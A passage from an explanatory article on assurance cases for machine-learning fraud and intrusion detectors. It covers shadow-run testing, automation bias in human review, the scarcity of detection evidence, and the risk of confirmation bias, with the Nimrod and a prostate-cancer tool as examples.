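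A shadow run is harder to interpret as a test of fraud detection. Suppose that on a typical day each model flags 600 payments that the other doesn't. The 600 that only the new model flagged go through, so later disputes will show how many were frauds. If the bank declines the 600 that only the live model flagged, nobody will find out how many of those were frauds. This hypothetical bank mostly prompts customers about flagged payments instead of declining them, so their answers provide much of the missing information.

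The comparison also favours the new model because fraudsters have had months to learn what the live model misses and no chance to adapt to the new one. The frauds that get through are, by definition, the live model's failures, and almost any different model will catch some of them. Part of that advantage will disappear once fraudsters adapt. Four weeks of shadow running, plus a month for disputes, is also too slow for a model that retrains nightly, so the bank would reserve the full procedure for design changes.

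### What human reviewers can add

A reviewer can serve as a safeguard in an AMLAS case, but Hawkins and colleagues say the case must account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output.

The hypothetical bank has about 2,700 alerts a day, of which 700 are frauds and about 2,000 are false. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 225 hours, or more than 30 full-time analysts every day of the week, so most alerts go to the customer instead. But customers will usually confirm a payment that a criminal has talked them into making, and a thief who controls a customer's phone will confirm a fraudulent payment.

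The bank can measure what its analysts contribute by slipping 100 old cases with known outcomes into the queue, half of which the model got wrong. If analysts agree with the model on nearly all of them, the bank can't count review as a safeguard in its assurance case. Hiding the score from some analysts would show whether the score itself sways them. Review can't catch frauds that the model scores as safe, because analysts never see them.

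### What differs for an intrusion detector

The same six claims work for an intrusion detector, but most of the tests change.

| Part of the case | Card-fraud model | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests count | Payments | Intrusions, each of which may involve thousands of flows |
| Limit on false alarms | Share of honest payments flagged | Number of alerts that analysts can handle in a day |
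| Detection test | Past frauds | Staged attacks on the organisation's own network, including types absent from training |
| Later data | The following months | The following months, and each new site or kind of device |
| Feasible evasion | Altered records and test purchases | Real traffic or files that still carry out the attack |
| Labels | Disputes and investigators' findings | Staged attacks and past incidents; an intrusion that nobody notices stays labelled harmless |
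| Release | 1% of payments first | A few less important machines first, with alerts but no blocking |
| Fallback | Simple rules | Signatures, login records and manual searches |
| Owner of the whole case | Head of card fraud | Chief information security officer |

Evidence about false alarms is easy to collect. If analysts can handle 50 false alerts a day and the network produces 10 million flows a day, the detector can wrongly flag at most five flows in a million. A few weeks of ordinary traffic is enough to test whether it stays within that limit.

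Evidence about detection is scarce. An organisation might stage 20 intrusions a year. If the detector catches all 20, the exact 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 14%, and even that is optimistic because real intruders choose their own methods. A supplier's benchmark score can't replace this missing evidence. Le advises researchers to state which population a result applies to and when it would not hold, which would improve any claim in either assurance case.

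### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

People write an assurance case to show that a model is acceptable, and people who look for support for a conclusion tend to find it. Every AMLAS argument pattern begins with a claim that something is satisfied or sufficient. A tidy tree of claims can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The best-known example of starting from the conclusion is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review concluded that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the safety case.

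One reply is that optimistic assumptions do more damage when nobody writes them down. A bank without an assurance case still assumes that its labels are sound and its fallback works, but critics have no written claims to attack. AMLAS also provides some protection, since Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and to be more independent for more critical models. A bank could go further by setting the pass marks before testing, logging every test, including failures, and paying someone to write the strongest case against the model.

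These replies are reasonable, but they depend on people behaving well. The validation team works for the same bank as the developers. The person who sets a pass mark of 70% often already has a fair idea that the model scores about 73%. An opposing case helps only if the person who approves the model reads it and is free to reject the model.

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases lead to better decisions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calls their use for machine learning an emerging consensus, but popularity doesn't show that they work. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" for AMLAS. Teams have used it for a sepsis treatment system, an emergency brake and a wildfire alarm, so it is at least possible to finish a case.

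The most telling example may be a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. After deployment, users found a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then revised its hazard analysis. A supporter could say that the method led the team to correct its own work, while a sceptic could say that the finished case had overlooked a serious hazard. To help settle this disagreement, researchers could plant flaws in a fraud model's evidence, give it to some reviewers as an assurance case and to others as ordinary test reports, and count how many flaws each group finds.
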